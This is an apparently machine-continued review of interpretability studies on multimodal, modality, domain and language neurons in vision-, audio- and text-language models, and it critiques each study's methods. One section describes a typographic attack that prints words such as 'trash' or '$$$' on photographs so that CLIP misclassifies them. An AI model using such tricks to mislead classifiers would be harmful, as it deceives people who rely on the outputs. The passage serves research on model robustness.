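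The encoder's response to written words also depended on their script. CLIP's training data were filtered to be English, but one neuron responded to images of the written phrases "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that activated neurons for its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing instead activated neurons for the region where people use it, so the encoder recognized the script but apparently not the words.

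### Unrelated things with similar names

Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to things whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the encoder may have confused the words early in training, and that each neuron then came to respond to other images connected with each word. If so, learning to read can cause a neuron to respond to unrelated images. They don't rule out coincidence, because some of the many possible pairs of concepts will have similar names by chance. Spelling also can't explain some polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both waste containers and necklaces.

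A neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated things may be responding to a visual detail they share. Goh and colleagues discuss a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cars and to cats' heads. They conclude that it responds to each separately, rather than to a shape common to headlights and eyes, because feature visualization produced a whole cat's head with whiskers as well as the metal and corners of a car.

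### Objects with the wrong label

Because the same neurons respond to objects and to written words, a written word can change how CLIP classifies an object. Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often CLIP's top answer changed to the class they were aiming for:

| Text added | Class aimed for | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
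| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative because "meow" and "$$$" aren't names of the classes, so the encoder must associate them with cats and money. The success rates are weak evidence of how well ordinary words would work, though, because Goh and colleagues searched for text that worked well.

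The experiment is also weak evidence about any single neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, attributes the piggy bank errors to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". But printing "$$$" on a photograph changes the activations of many neurons at once. In a test on emotions, Goh and colleagues raised the activation of a single neuron while the encoder processed a blank image, and CLIP then gave the matching emotion word a higher score. This shows that such a neuron can affect how strongly CLIP matches an image to a word, but not that the neuron is necessary for the match.

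### Images in a model trained only on text

Most vision-language assistants train on images and text together, so their neurons could have formed from both. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that combines GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. A single matrix, trained on captions, converts BEIT's 196 patch vectors to the width of GPT-J's embeddings, while GPT-J's weights stay fixed. GPT-J's neurons must therefore have formed on text, and training the matrix only made it possible for images to activate them.

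GPT-J itself has to turn the converted patches into words, because the matrix doesn't simply map patches to the embeddings of suitable words. Schwettmann and colleagues listed the five tokens closest to each converted patch and used CLIPScore to measure how well they matched the image. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 23.62 for the model's captions. The converted patches must still carry information about the image, because GPT-J writes sensible captions from them.

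To find the neurons involved, they gave each neuron a score for the first noun in the caption:

score = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value at an image patch before the activation function, and y is the logit of the noun. The derivative of y with respect to Z measures how much the logit rises per unit of Z, so multiplying it by Z estimates how much the logit would fall if Z were zero. If Z is 2 and the derivative is 0.005, the neuron adds about 0.01 to the logit. The estimate is rough because it assumes the logit changes linearly with Z, but it requires only one backward pass for all neurons.

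They then multiplied each high-scoring neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, to find the words the neuron promotes. For example, a neuron in layer 14 is active on horses in images and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

Their published lists are less tidy than this example. For one photograph, the top 20 neurons include some that promote words for birds, aircraft, boats, insects and whales. The photograph is unlikely to show all of these, so some of the neurons probably respond to visual properties broader than the things those words name. Another neuron, which promotes "lihood" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of the seven photographs listed. It seems to have a general role in captioning, or at least a role that can't be inferred from the words it promotes.

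The scores are also small. The highest in these lists is 0.0214, so by this estimate removing that neuron would reduce the odds of the noun by only about 2 percent. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore ablated many neurons together. Removing the 6,400 with the highest scores, about 1.4 percent of the network, lowered the noun's probability by 80 percent on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the scores identify neurons that matter for the caption, but weaker evidence that those neurons carry the noun's meaning, because the drop was measured only for the noun used to rank them, and removing neurons needed for captions in general would also lower that noun's probability.

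One test of whether the neurons respond to specific meanings compared where each neuron was active in an image with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Across 12 categories, the high-scoring neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons did. In a second test, neurons chosen for one class of images were more active on new images of that class than on images of nine other classes. Both tests used images as input, so they don't show whether the horse neuron is active when GPT-J reads the word "horse".

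### Neurons that promote the next word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied two assistants, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with a simpler score. When the model is about to write a noun t, the score of a neuron is

score = a × (w · vₜ)

where a is its activation at the last token, w its output weights and vₜ the vector that gives the logit of t. If a is 2 and w · vₜ is 0.6, the neuron adds 1.2 to the logit directly. Unlike the gradient, this score ignores anything the neuron does through later layers. It also measures activity where the model writes the word, not on the image patches, which helps to explain why Pan and colleagues find their neurons mostly in the higher layers.

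Some of these neurons promote words with the same meaning in several languages. The top neuron for "church" in LLaVA promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while one in InstructBLIP promotes "church" and part of the Russian word for church.

Pan and colleagues measured sensitivity by comparing each noun with the ten tokens that its neurons promote most. In LLaVA, the neurons they selected had a BERTScore of 0.794, compared with 0.652 for neurons selected by Schwettmann and colleagues' method and 0.236 for the most active neurons. But the score Pan and colleagues used to select neurons already favours those whose output weights point towards the noun, which partly accounts for the close match.

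They also checked whether a noun's top neurons stay the same across images. For common nouns, all five images tested shared more than 20 percent of the top 100 neurons in LLaVA and mostly more than 40 percent in InstructBLIP. This is better evidence of a stable role, but that role may be to produce the word, in which case a model might use the same neurons to write "church" in a conversation without images.

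To measure specificity, the researchers took the top neuron for each of many images and averaged its score over two sets of words. In LLaVA, the average was 2.333 for ten related words and 0.014 for ten random ones. This comparison is nearly circular, because the related words are the ones the neuron promotes most. If a neuron's effects on 32,000 tokens were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the ten largest would average more than three standard deviations above zero, while ten random ones would average close to zero, so the neuron would pass the test without having any meaning.

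To test causation, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for each noun in LLaVA's description of a photograph, which mentioned a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. Changing the neurons for "sky" produced a fluent caption without the sky, but changing those for "branches" produced gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons had no effect. That control doesn't tell us much, because the noise reaches the residual stream only in proportion to a neuron's activation, and the random neurons may have been almost inactive. Neurons as active as the top five would have been a fairer comparison.

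Their editing experiment is more convincing. To make LLaVA write "cat" instead of "bird", they adjusted each neuron's output weights w to reduce

a × (w · v_bird − w · v_cat) + β × (size of the change in w)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and w · v_bird is 1.0 and w · v_cat is 0.1. The neuron then adds 2.0 to the logit of "bird" and 0.2 to that of "cat". If the edit changes the dot products to 0.2 and 1.2, the neuron adds 0.4 and 2.4 instead. The penalty, weighted by β, keeps the change small.

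Pan and colleagues made the edit using one photograph of a bird. The edited model described a second photograph of a bird as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water", but its caption for a river without birds didn't change. The neurons must therefore be active when LLaVA is about to write "bird". The experiment changes the word that the model writes, so it doesn't show that these neurons recognize birds. Pan and colleagues also tested the edit only on image captions. If the edited model also wrote "cat" when answering a written question about birds, the neurons would clearly serve both text and image input.

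### What the strongest activations leave out

Researchers often label a neuron after looking at the inputs that activate it most, which can make the neuron seem more selective than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is above 30 on 100 images, 95 of which show one politician, and between 5 and 30 on another 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show him. He appears in 95 percent of the images with activations above 30, but in only 11 percent (1,095 of 10,100) of all the images with activations above 5.

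Goh and colleagues sampled images across the full activation range of a few CLIP neurons. They divided each range into equal intervals, took the same number of images from each interval and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. For the Trump neuron they used about 650 images. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while those with weaker activations included some of his associates.

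Another neuron, for East Africa, seemed to change meaning with activation strength. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols. Its medium activations, which were far more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of people in the photographs. Someone who saw only the images that activated it most strongly would describe it as a neuron for national symbols and miss what it usually responds to.

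This method shows what a neuron responds to at a given activation, but not how many relevant images it fails to respond to. Most images produce activations near zero, so a few photographs of Trump among them would be easy to overlook. To check for such failures, Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of particular people and measured the activations for each person.

Weak activations aren't always important, because later layers may not use them. Weighting each activation by its effect on the output would be best. In gated neurons, values far below zero also change the residual stream, but a list of the highest activations leaves them out.

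### Matching text and image responses in LLaVA

Xu and colleagues recorded activations on both text and image tokens in LLaVA 1.5, so their study comes closer to testing whether a neuron responds to the same meaning in both forms. They report that in most cases, a multimodal neuron does respond to the same concept in text and images. One of their neurons responds to ties, and another to actions such as walking and running. However, they base this finding on inspecting examples, and their method of selecting neurons favours it.

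They classify each neuron using the 50 samples, out of 23,000, that activate it most. A sample counts as multimodal if the neuron is highly active on more than four image tokens and more than two text tokens. If a neuron reached 9 on a hundred photographs of dogs and 4 on a thousand texts containing an unrelated word, none of those texts would be among the top 50, even though 4 is above their threshold for text.

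Their material makes unrelated responses even harder to find. Each image is paired with a detailed description of it, so text and image nearly always share a topic. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs and to the word "tax" would rarely respond to both in one sample, because descriptions of dogs seldom mention tax, and it would probably be classified as a visual neuron. The multimodal class therefore consists mainly of neurons whose two triggers tend to occur together, so their meanings, unsurprisingly, usually match.

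Testing the modalities separately would avoid this problem. Researchers could measure a neuron's average activation for each of many concepts, first on images without text and then on text without images, and correlate the two lists. If the averages for doughnuts, dogs and trains are 8, 0 and 0 on images and 6, 0 and 0 on text, the correlation is 1. If the neuron instead responds to trains in text, with averages of 0, 0 and 6, the correlation is −0.5. Over many concepts, unrelated responses would give a correlation near zero.

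Even a correlation of 1 might not mean that the neuron does the same thing in both modalities. Xu and colleagues record only the gate factor, so their data don't show whether u · x reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution. If the gate factor is 2 for both a picture of a doughnut and the word "doughnut", but u · x is 1.5 for the picture and −1.5 for the word, the neuron adds three times its output weights for the picture and subtracts the same amount for the word.

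## Modality and domain neurons in vision-language assistants

Finding a few neurons that respond to matching pictures and words reveals little about the rest of a model. Some researchers have therefore sorted all of an assistant's neurons, either by modality (image or text tokens) or by domain (the kind of picture, such as medical scans or documents). They mostly adapt measures from work on languages, and as in that work, it is unclear whether a neuron that prefers one kind of input is needed to process it.

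### Four classes of neuron

Xu and colleagues classified the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5's language model as visual, text, multimodal or unknown. For each neuron, they took the 50 image–description pairs that activate it most and checked whether it was highly active on only the image tokens, only the text tokens, both or neither. If a neuron is highly active only on the image in 30 of the 50 pairs, they give it a 60 percent probability of being visual. The table shows the share of neurons with a probability above 80 percent for one class.

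| Class | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No class above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

About seven in ten neurons don't clearly belong to any class, so the four classes are better seen as regions of a continuum. In both models, the most clearly visual and text neurons are mainly in early and middle layers, while the most clearly multimodal ones are mainly in late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes each modality separately and then combines them.

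That account needs some caution, because the classes are based only on the token positions where a neuron is active. Attention copies information from the image to the positions of later text tokens, so a neuron active only on text tokens may still be processing image information.

Xu and colleagues' automatic explanations offer a rough numerical check on their claim that multimodal neurons usually have matching meanings in images and text. GPT-4o was given five of a neuron's strongest samples and described in one sentence what activates it. GPT-4o then used that sentence to predict the neuron's activations on the text of new samples, while Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in pictures, predicted them on the images. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.240 for text neurons, 0.160 for visual neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons, for which the researchers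 averaged the image and text correlations.

These correlations are low, partly because the image predictions mark each patch as either on or off, while real activations vary in strength. But explanations written from five random samples scored 0.175 for multimodal neurons and 0.140 for visual ones, only slightly below explanations written from the strongest samples. The scores therefore add little support for the claim of matching meanings. Some multimodal neurons are also polysemantic, including one that responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

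### Unknown neurons are not idle

Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as having low activations on both kinds of token and suspect that many are redundant. However, they rescale every neuron so that its highest activation is 10, and their classification requires at least three highly active text tokens. A neuron could therefore be very selective, reaching 10 on a rare word that occurs once in a description and staying near zero on everything else, and still count as unknown.

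The ablation results also suggest that LLaVA uses its unknown neurons, though they matter less than average. Xu and colleagues removed the neurons most likely to be unknown and tested the model on 1,000 questions about images, which it originally answered with 65.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they removed 3.2 percent of all neurons in this way, and by 6.7 points when they removed 14.6 percent. Removing random sets of the same sizes lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 11.3 points. The researchers didn't remove the visual, text or multimodal neurons, so their study doesn't show that processing images depends on the visual ones.

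### Neurons for documents, scans and satellite pictures

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea behind LAPE to image domains instead of languages. They used questions about everyday scenes, medical images, documents, views from a car, and satellite or aerial images (remote sensing). They computed the same entropy over these five domains, so a neuron that is active mainly in one or two of them gets a low score. They classed the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores as domain-specific and used a further activity threshold to assign them to domains.

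They tested LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, searching the image encoder and the connector as well as the language model. In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, remote sensing has 2,120 neurons, driving 1,536, medicine 915, everyday scenes 683 and documents 423. Each selected neuron belongs to about 1.6 domains on average, so many belong to more than one.

As with LAPE, a fixed cut-off yields "specific" neurons in any network, so the method can't show whether domains resemble languages, which have strongly selective neurons, or school subjects, for which Armstrong and colleagues found none. The activity counts also include question tokens, so a neuron that responds to the wording of questions about satellite images could look like one that responds to the images themselves.

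Huo and colleagues propose that image features pass through the language model in three stages. The first layers bring the features closer to the representations of words, and domain neurons are common towards the end of this stage. Their number then drops sharply as the model processes the features in a more general form. The number rises again near the output, where the model prepares its answer.

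They looked for support with the logit lens, which turns vectors from intermediate layers into next-token probabilities. On a satellite picture of New York, the candidates at one image token included "Baltimore". Across the dataset, probabilities were spread over many tokens in early layers and became more concentrated in middle layers. The probabilities were more spread out at image tokens than at text tokens, which they interpret as a sign that an image token represents a mixture of concepts. But models usually aren't trained to predict the next token at image positions, so spread-out predictions there are unsurprising whatever the vectors represent.

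### A large disturbance and nearly the same answers

The most puzzling result comes from switching domain neurons off. Huo and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden states before and after, dividing the length of the difference by the length of the original. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT when they deactivated each domain's neurons in all parts of the model:

| Domain | Score before | Score after | Hidden-state change | Change with random neurons |
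|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 73.5 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Medicine | 34.4 | 34.5 | 31.0% | 18.9% |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 | 46.8% | 21.8% |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 | 38.5 | 49.9% | 32.8% |

For documents, the hidden states change by almost half, but the score falls by only 2.2 points. The largest loss is 4.0 points, in remote sensing, and the driving score rises. The abstract's "10% change of accuracy at most" is presumably relative, since 4.0 is 9.4 percent of 42.5. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about these domains that they don't fully use.

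A large change in a hidden state doesn't necessarily affect the answer, though. Suppose the state is (0.1, 5) and the model answers "yes" whenever the first number is positive. Changing the second number to 2.5 alters the state by 50 percent but doesn't change the answer. The answer does reverse if the first number changes to −0.1, which alters the state by only 4 percent.

The published formula also doesn't restrict the comparison to the position where the model generates its answer. If the comparison includes the image tokens, much of the measured change may be irrelevant, because the model doesn't use the last layer's states at those positions.

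The results for separate parts of the model strengthen this doubt. Deactivating the remote-sensing neurons in the image encoder alone changes the hidden states by 49.9 percent but lowers the score by only 0.4 points. Deactivating those in the language model changes the states by 0.02 percent but lowers the score by 1.5 points. Hidden-state change is therefore a poor guide to how much the answers depend on a set of neurons.

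Redundancy could also explain the small losses, since other neurons may carry the same information. Results from the 7-billion-parameter model hint at this. For documents, deactivating the neurons in the image encoder lowers performance by 0.9 points and deactivating those in the language model lowers it by 0.2, but deactivating both, along with the connector's, lowers it by 2.2. For remote sensing, the corresponding losses are 0.4, 1.5 and 4.0. The pattern doesn't hold in the 13-billion-parameter version, where deactivating the remote-sensing neurons in the language model lowers performance by 5.9 points and deactivating those in all three modules lowers it by 4.0.

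The benchmarks are probably too insensitive to settle the matter. The driving scores for the smaller models change in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests that the test set has about 500 questions, and Huo and colleagues matched the other test sets to that size. With 500 questions, a score of 42.5 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The models also give short answers, which can stay the same even if the correct answer becomes much less probable. Huo and colleagues include a random control for the hidden states but not for the scores.

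These problems make it premature to conclude that domain information goes unused. A better test would measure the probability of the correct answer with and without the neurons. The researchers could also test for redundancy by checking whether a classifier can still identify the domain from the remaining activations.

### Scoring neurons by kind of token

*MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) looked for modality-specific neurons in Qwen2-VL, which processes images and video, and in Qwen2-Audio. It divided the tokens of each input into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, such as the markers that separate parts of a prompt. For each neuron and token type, it computed five importance scores: the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, its average activation, its highest activation, and two averages weighted by how much attention a token receives from other tokens or gives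 to them.

The scores can rank neurons differently. A neuron with activations of 0.1 on each of four image tokens is active on all of them, but its average and maximum are only 0.1. Another with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 is active on a quarter of the tokens, with an average of 2 and a maximum of 8. Huang and colleagues combine the scores with adjustable weights and sum the results over many samples.

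They then compare four ways of selecting neurons. Suppose they want 600 neurons from a model with ten layers and three kinds of token:

- The uniform strategy takes 20 for each kind of token in each layer.
- A strategy that is uniform only across modalities takes 200 for each kind of token, from any layer.
- A strategy that is uniform only across layers takes 60 from each layer, for any kind of token.
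- The adaptive strategy takes the 600 highest scores wherever they occur.

None of these strategies compares a neuron's scores for different modalities, so the selected neurons are important for a modality by this measure but not necessarily specific to it. For example, a neuron with an importance of 9 for images and 8 for text would rank above one with 5 for images and 0 for text. In their study of languages, Armstrong and colleagues set aside the neurons with the largest activations because removing them harms everything. MINER's average and maximum scores favour such neurons.

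### Losses that spread across modalities

Huang and colleagues set 2 percent of the neurons to zero, using masks (lists of neurons to switch off) built from different combinations of datasets. The most damaging mask lowered Qwen2-VL's average score, which combines accuracies with three measures of caption quality, from 0.56 to 0.24. This was the lowest of 15 results, whose mean was 0.40. Random masks of the same size had almost no effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images.

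In Qwen2-Audio, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.31, but the pattern of losses doesn't suggest specialization. A mask based on speech recordings lowered the speech recognition score from 0.94 to 0.85 and accuracy on MMLU, a text-only exam, from 0.40 to 0.01. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 0.25, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. The mask also included neurons selected for the text of the transcription prompt, which may account for some of the loss. Showing specificity would require masking the neurons of one modality at a time and testing each mask on every modality.

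The results also depend strongly on how neurons are scored. With the adaptive strategy, masking neurons by average activation alone left TextVQA accuracy at 0.89, and masking by maximum activation alone left it at 0.85, both close to the original 0.90. Giving the two scores equal weight lowered accuracy to 0.17. The equal-weight mask may have included a few critical neurons that the other two left out.

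Another assistant does have such neurons. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) ranked LLaVA 1.5's neurons by the size of their activations. Switching off the gates of five neurons in the language model left it unable to describe any of ten kinds of object. On photographs of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 8,820, and the model produced only end-of-text markers. Ablating parts of the image encoder or connector only degraded visual understanding.

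InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing 1,200 to 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. These neurons were selected partly by gradients, so the result isn't directly comparable with LLaVA's. Even so, the LLaVA result shows that general damage to language generation can cause a large loss on a visual task.

### Tentacles and telomeres

Huang and colleagues also plotted token vectors from Qwen2-Audio in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. In deeper layers, the cloud of audio tokens extended narrow "tentacles" towards the other tokens. They call this "semantic probing" and suggest that the model aligns only key pieces of audio information with text, rather than the whole audio space.

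"Semantic telomeres" are the special tokens. The text tokens formed round clusters that stretched into strips in deeper layers, and the special tokens settled at the ends of the strips, like telomeres at the ends of chromosomes. The researchers don't know what causes either pattern. t-SNE can distort shapes and the distances between clusters, so the tentacles and strips may not exist in the original vectors.

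### Three definitions compared

| | Four classes | Domain entropy | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for sorting | Active tokens in the 50 strongest samples | Activity across five domains | Response to one kind of token |
| Compares categories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neurons removed | 3.2–14.6%, unknown class only | 0.2–0.6% per domain in the 7B LLaVA-NeXT | 2% |
| Random control | For accuracy | For hidden states only | For accuracy |
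| Largest reported loss | 6.7 points (random: 11.3) | 5.9 points (13B model) | 73 points on TextVQA (random: 0) |

The method that does the most damage is the only one that doesn't compare categories. This fits the evidence from languages that a neuron's selectivity and its importance are different properties, although the methods removed different numbers of neurons from different models.

The definitions also help explain a disagreement about layers. Huang and colleagues look at neurons with high scores for any one kind of token, find most of them in early layers, and infer that modalities converge there. Xu and colleagues look at multimodal neurons, which are active on both images and text, and find them mainly in late layers. The two findings can both be true, but only the second bears directly on where the modalities meet.

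### The same fact from a name or a picture

An assistant can often answer a factual question about a person from either their name or a photograph. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it uses the same neurons in both cases. They asked each question with the name alone, with an image alone, and with both. They ranked neurons by how much each directly raised the answer's logit, the same score Pan and colleagues used for nouns in captions.

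In InstructBLIP, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most for the name and the 1,000 that contributed most for the image had an overlap of only 0.022. The overlap between the image alone and the image with the name was 0.93, so when both are given, the top neurons are mostly the same as for the image alone. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between name and image was about 0.3, so the separation varies between models.

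Fu and colleagues conclude that models store the same fact in separate pathways, which would explain why edits made with an image can fail on text-only questions. With one neuron-editing method, edits to InstructBLIP succeeded on 86 percent of questions with images and 68 percent of those without. In LLaVA the figures were 97 and 93 percent, even though they describe the overlap between its top neurons for the two kinds of question as very low. Low overlap therefore doesn't prevent an edit from carrying over. The model may use different neurons to produce the answer in each case but share some information in earlier layers.

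### Emotions and animal sounds

Audio gives another way to test whether models share neurons between modalities. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons tied to emotion. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a direct comparison with text.

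They studied emotions, animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken languages in three models. For "angry", they took each neuron's average activation on angry voices and subtracted its average on other emotions. They did the same with written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry", and kept the neurons that ranked near the top of both lists. Unlike MINER, this method compares categories, and it presents audio and text separately, so a neuron can't be selected just because audio and text occur together.

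Matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task that had enough labels for a significance test. Comparing whole activation vectors barely showed this difference, because most of the similarity between vectors was unrelated to the label.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these neurons by setting increasingly large groups of them to zero. They recorded how many neurons they had to zero before accuracy on a task fell by more than a tenth of its original value, and how many before the same happened on the other tasks.

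| Neurons for | Qwen2.5-Omni, own task | Qwen2.5-Omni, other tasks | DeSTA2.5-Audio, own task | DeSTA2.5-Audio, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 | 36,014 | 5,973 | 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 | 71,812 | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 | 264,115 | 317 | 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 | 107,461 | 5,430 | 5,430 |

The third model, Audio Flamingo 3, also lost accuracy on the relevant task first in all four cases, though its result for gender was unstable when the researchers resampled the test questions. This is better evidence of specialization than MINER provides, because it compares the damage across tasks. Removing the shared neurons damaged the models, but removing the same number of the most audio-specific neurons did about as much damage, so the shared neurons are not clearly more important.

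Lin and colleagues also used text to change what the models reported hearing. They took the difference between a neuron's average activations on two written descriptions and added a multiple of it while the model processed audio. For 42 of 72 labels, this raised the rate of the intended answer more than changing random neurons did. With silent recordings, the intervention could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" every time, compared with 20 percent of the time without intervention and 45 percent with the most effective random set.

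The effects were weakest in DeSTA2.5-Audio, with 7 of 24 labels. This model also receives a written transcript of any speech, which reveals the spoken language even when the neurons for it are off. The transcript can't explain the model's result for animal sounds, which almost never produce one. DeSTA2.5-Audio's developers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only an adapter for audio, which may have left audio and text less closely connected. It also uses a different language model from the other two models, so Lin and colleagues can't tell which difference matters.

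## What changing language neurons does to the output language

Tang and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 model answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time. They corrected this by increasing the activation of its Indonesian neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the current token and averages 2 on Indonesian text. A researcher can replace the activation with 2, add 2 to it to get 2.5, or multiply it by some factor. Multiplying by zero switches the neuron off. Many experiments combine two of these operations, using one to activate the target language's neurons and the other to suppress those of the prompt's language.

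Tang and colleagues used replacement, raising each selected neuron to its average value in the language of the question. Kojima and colleagues also replaced activations but used the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The table shows Tang and colleagues' results, with GPT-4's grades for content on a ten-point scale.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
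|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, before | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Right language, steered | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Content grade, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Content grade, steered | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

The effect on language is large and consistent. Quality grades rise by an average of only 0.16 points, an improvement Tang and colleagues call remarkable, and the Vietnamese grade falls slightly. Deactivating random neurons in a separate test moved the grades by up to 0.26 points, and only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is clearly larger than that. The Indonesian grade hardly changed even though more than half of the answers switched language, which suggests that the content of the answers came from elsewhere in the model.

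They also suppressed the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones while the model answered a question in Spanish about time management. The answer was in fluent Chinese except for its first word, the English "Time".

### Adding instead of replacing

In *Language Arithmetics*, researchers added each neuron's average activation in the target language to its current activation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six short questions, such as "What is your favorite color?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in each of the other 20 languages. The fastText classifier identified the language of each answer.

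When the researchers used the most selective 5 percent of neurons and also zeroed the neurons of the question's language, adding succeeded in 55.4 percent of cases and replacing in 42.8 percent. Without the zeroing, the rates were 43.3 and 32.8 percent. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easiest languages to force, while languages that are probably rarer in the training data were harder.

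The researchers think that adding to a neuron's activation works better than replacing it because adding disturbs the model less. It preserves differences between tokens. Adding 2 turns activations of 0.5 and −0.5 into 2.5 and 1.5, whereas replacement sets both to 2. But adding may also work better because it raises activations further. Once the model has started writing in the target language, the neuron's own activation is about 2, and adding 2 raises it to about 4. Replacing activations with 4 would show whether the higher activation explains the difference.

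### Fallback languages

The same researchers then suppressed the neurons for one widely used language after another while the models answered 70 English questions. With its English neurons suppressed, Llama 3.1 answered some questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they suppressed French as well, the replies that changed language were mainly in Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Suppressing Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well led to more replies in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When they also suppressed German, Russian and Arabic, the model switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers were still in English, Spanish and French throughout.

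They describe this as an internal fallback mechanism, but no separate mechanism is needed to explain it. Suppose the first word of an answer has a 0.90 probability of being English, 0.06 of being Spanish and 0.04 of being Russian. Lowering the logits of all English words by 5 multiplies their odds by 0.0067, which makes Spanish the most probable language. The order of fallbacks may therefore just reflect how probable each language already was.

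French and Spanish share neurons, which could explain why Russian overtakes Spanish once French is suppressed. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) reports 253 Spanish neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model, and 100 of them are also French neurons, so suppressing French also suppresses many of the Spanish neurons.

The researchers had to set the neurons to −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo to produce these fallbacks, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. A neuron at −1 subtracts its output weights from the residual stream, so the experiment pushes the model away from a language in addition to removing the neurons' contribution.

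When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese in the largest Llama 2, the model answered one question about climbing Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. It also wrote two syllables of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. The model kept much of its Chinese but lost the usual script, which suggests that some of these neurons help to select characters.

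### How strongly to drive the neurons

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared several replacement values for LAPE neurons. For one, they averaged each neuron's activation over every sentence in the target language and took the highest of these averages. Another was the neuron's highest activation in the sentence being tested. They also tried zero and the 10th percentile.

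They gave small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs incomplete factual sentences, such as one to be completed with the country whose capital is Dublin. They compared the log-probabilities of the correct answer in the sentence's language and in the target language. Their score is the percentage of sentences for which the intervention shifted this difference towards the target language.

With Indonesian input sentences in Qwen2.5, the highest target-language average scored 95.7 percent over 14 target languages, compared with 69.7 percent for the sentence maximum, 43.7 percent for zero and 19.3 percent for the 10th percentile. (The published averages are lower, apparently because they divide the sum for 14 languages by 15.) The sentence maximum scored only 1.1 percent for Tamil, probably because Tamil neurons are hardly active anywhere in an Indonesian sentence, so even their maximum is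 small. The median of the sentence averages works as well as the highest average.

A high score doesn't mean that the model would answer in the target language. If an English answer has a log-probability of −0.5 and the Chinese one −12, and steering towards Chinese changes them to −0.6 and −11.9, the sentence counts as a success even though the English answer is still about 80,000 times as probable. The score can also rise because an intervention makes the original-language answer less probable. This may be why zeroing the English neurons in Gemma 2 moved every Indonesian sentence towards English, just as amplifying them did.

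### Translating without being told the language

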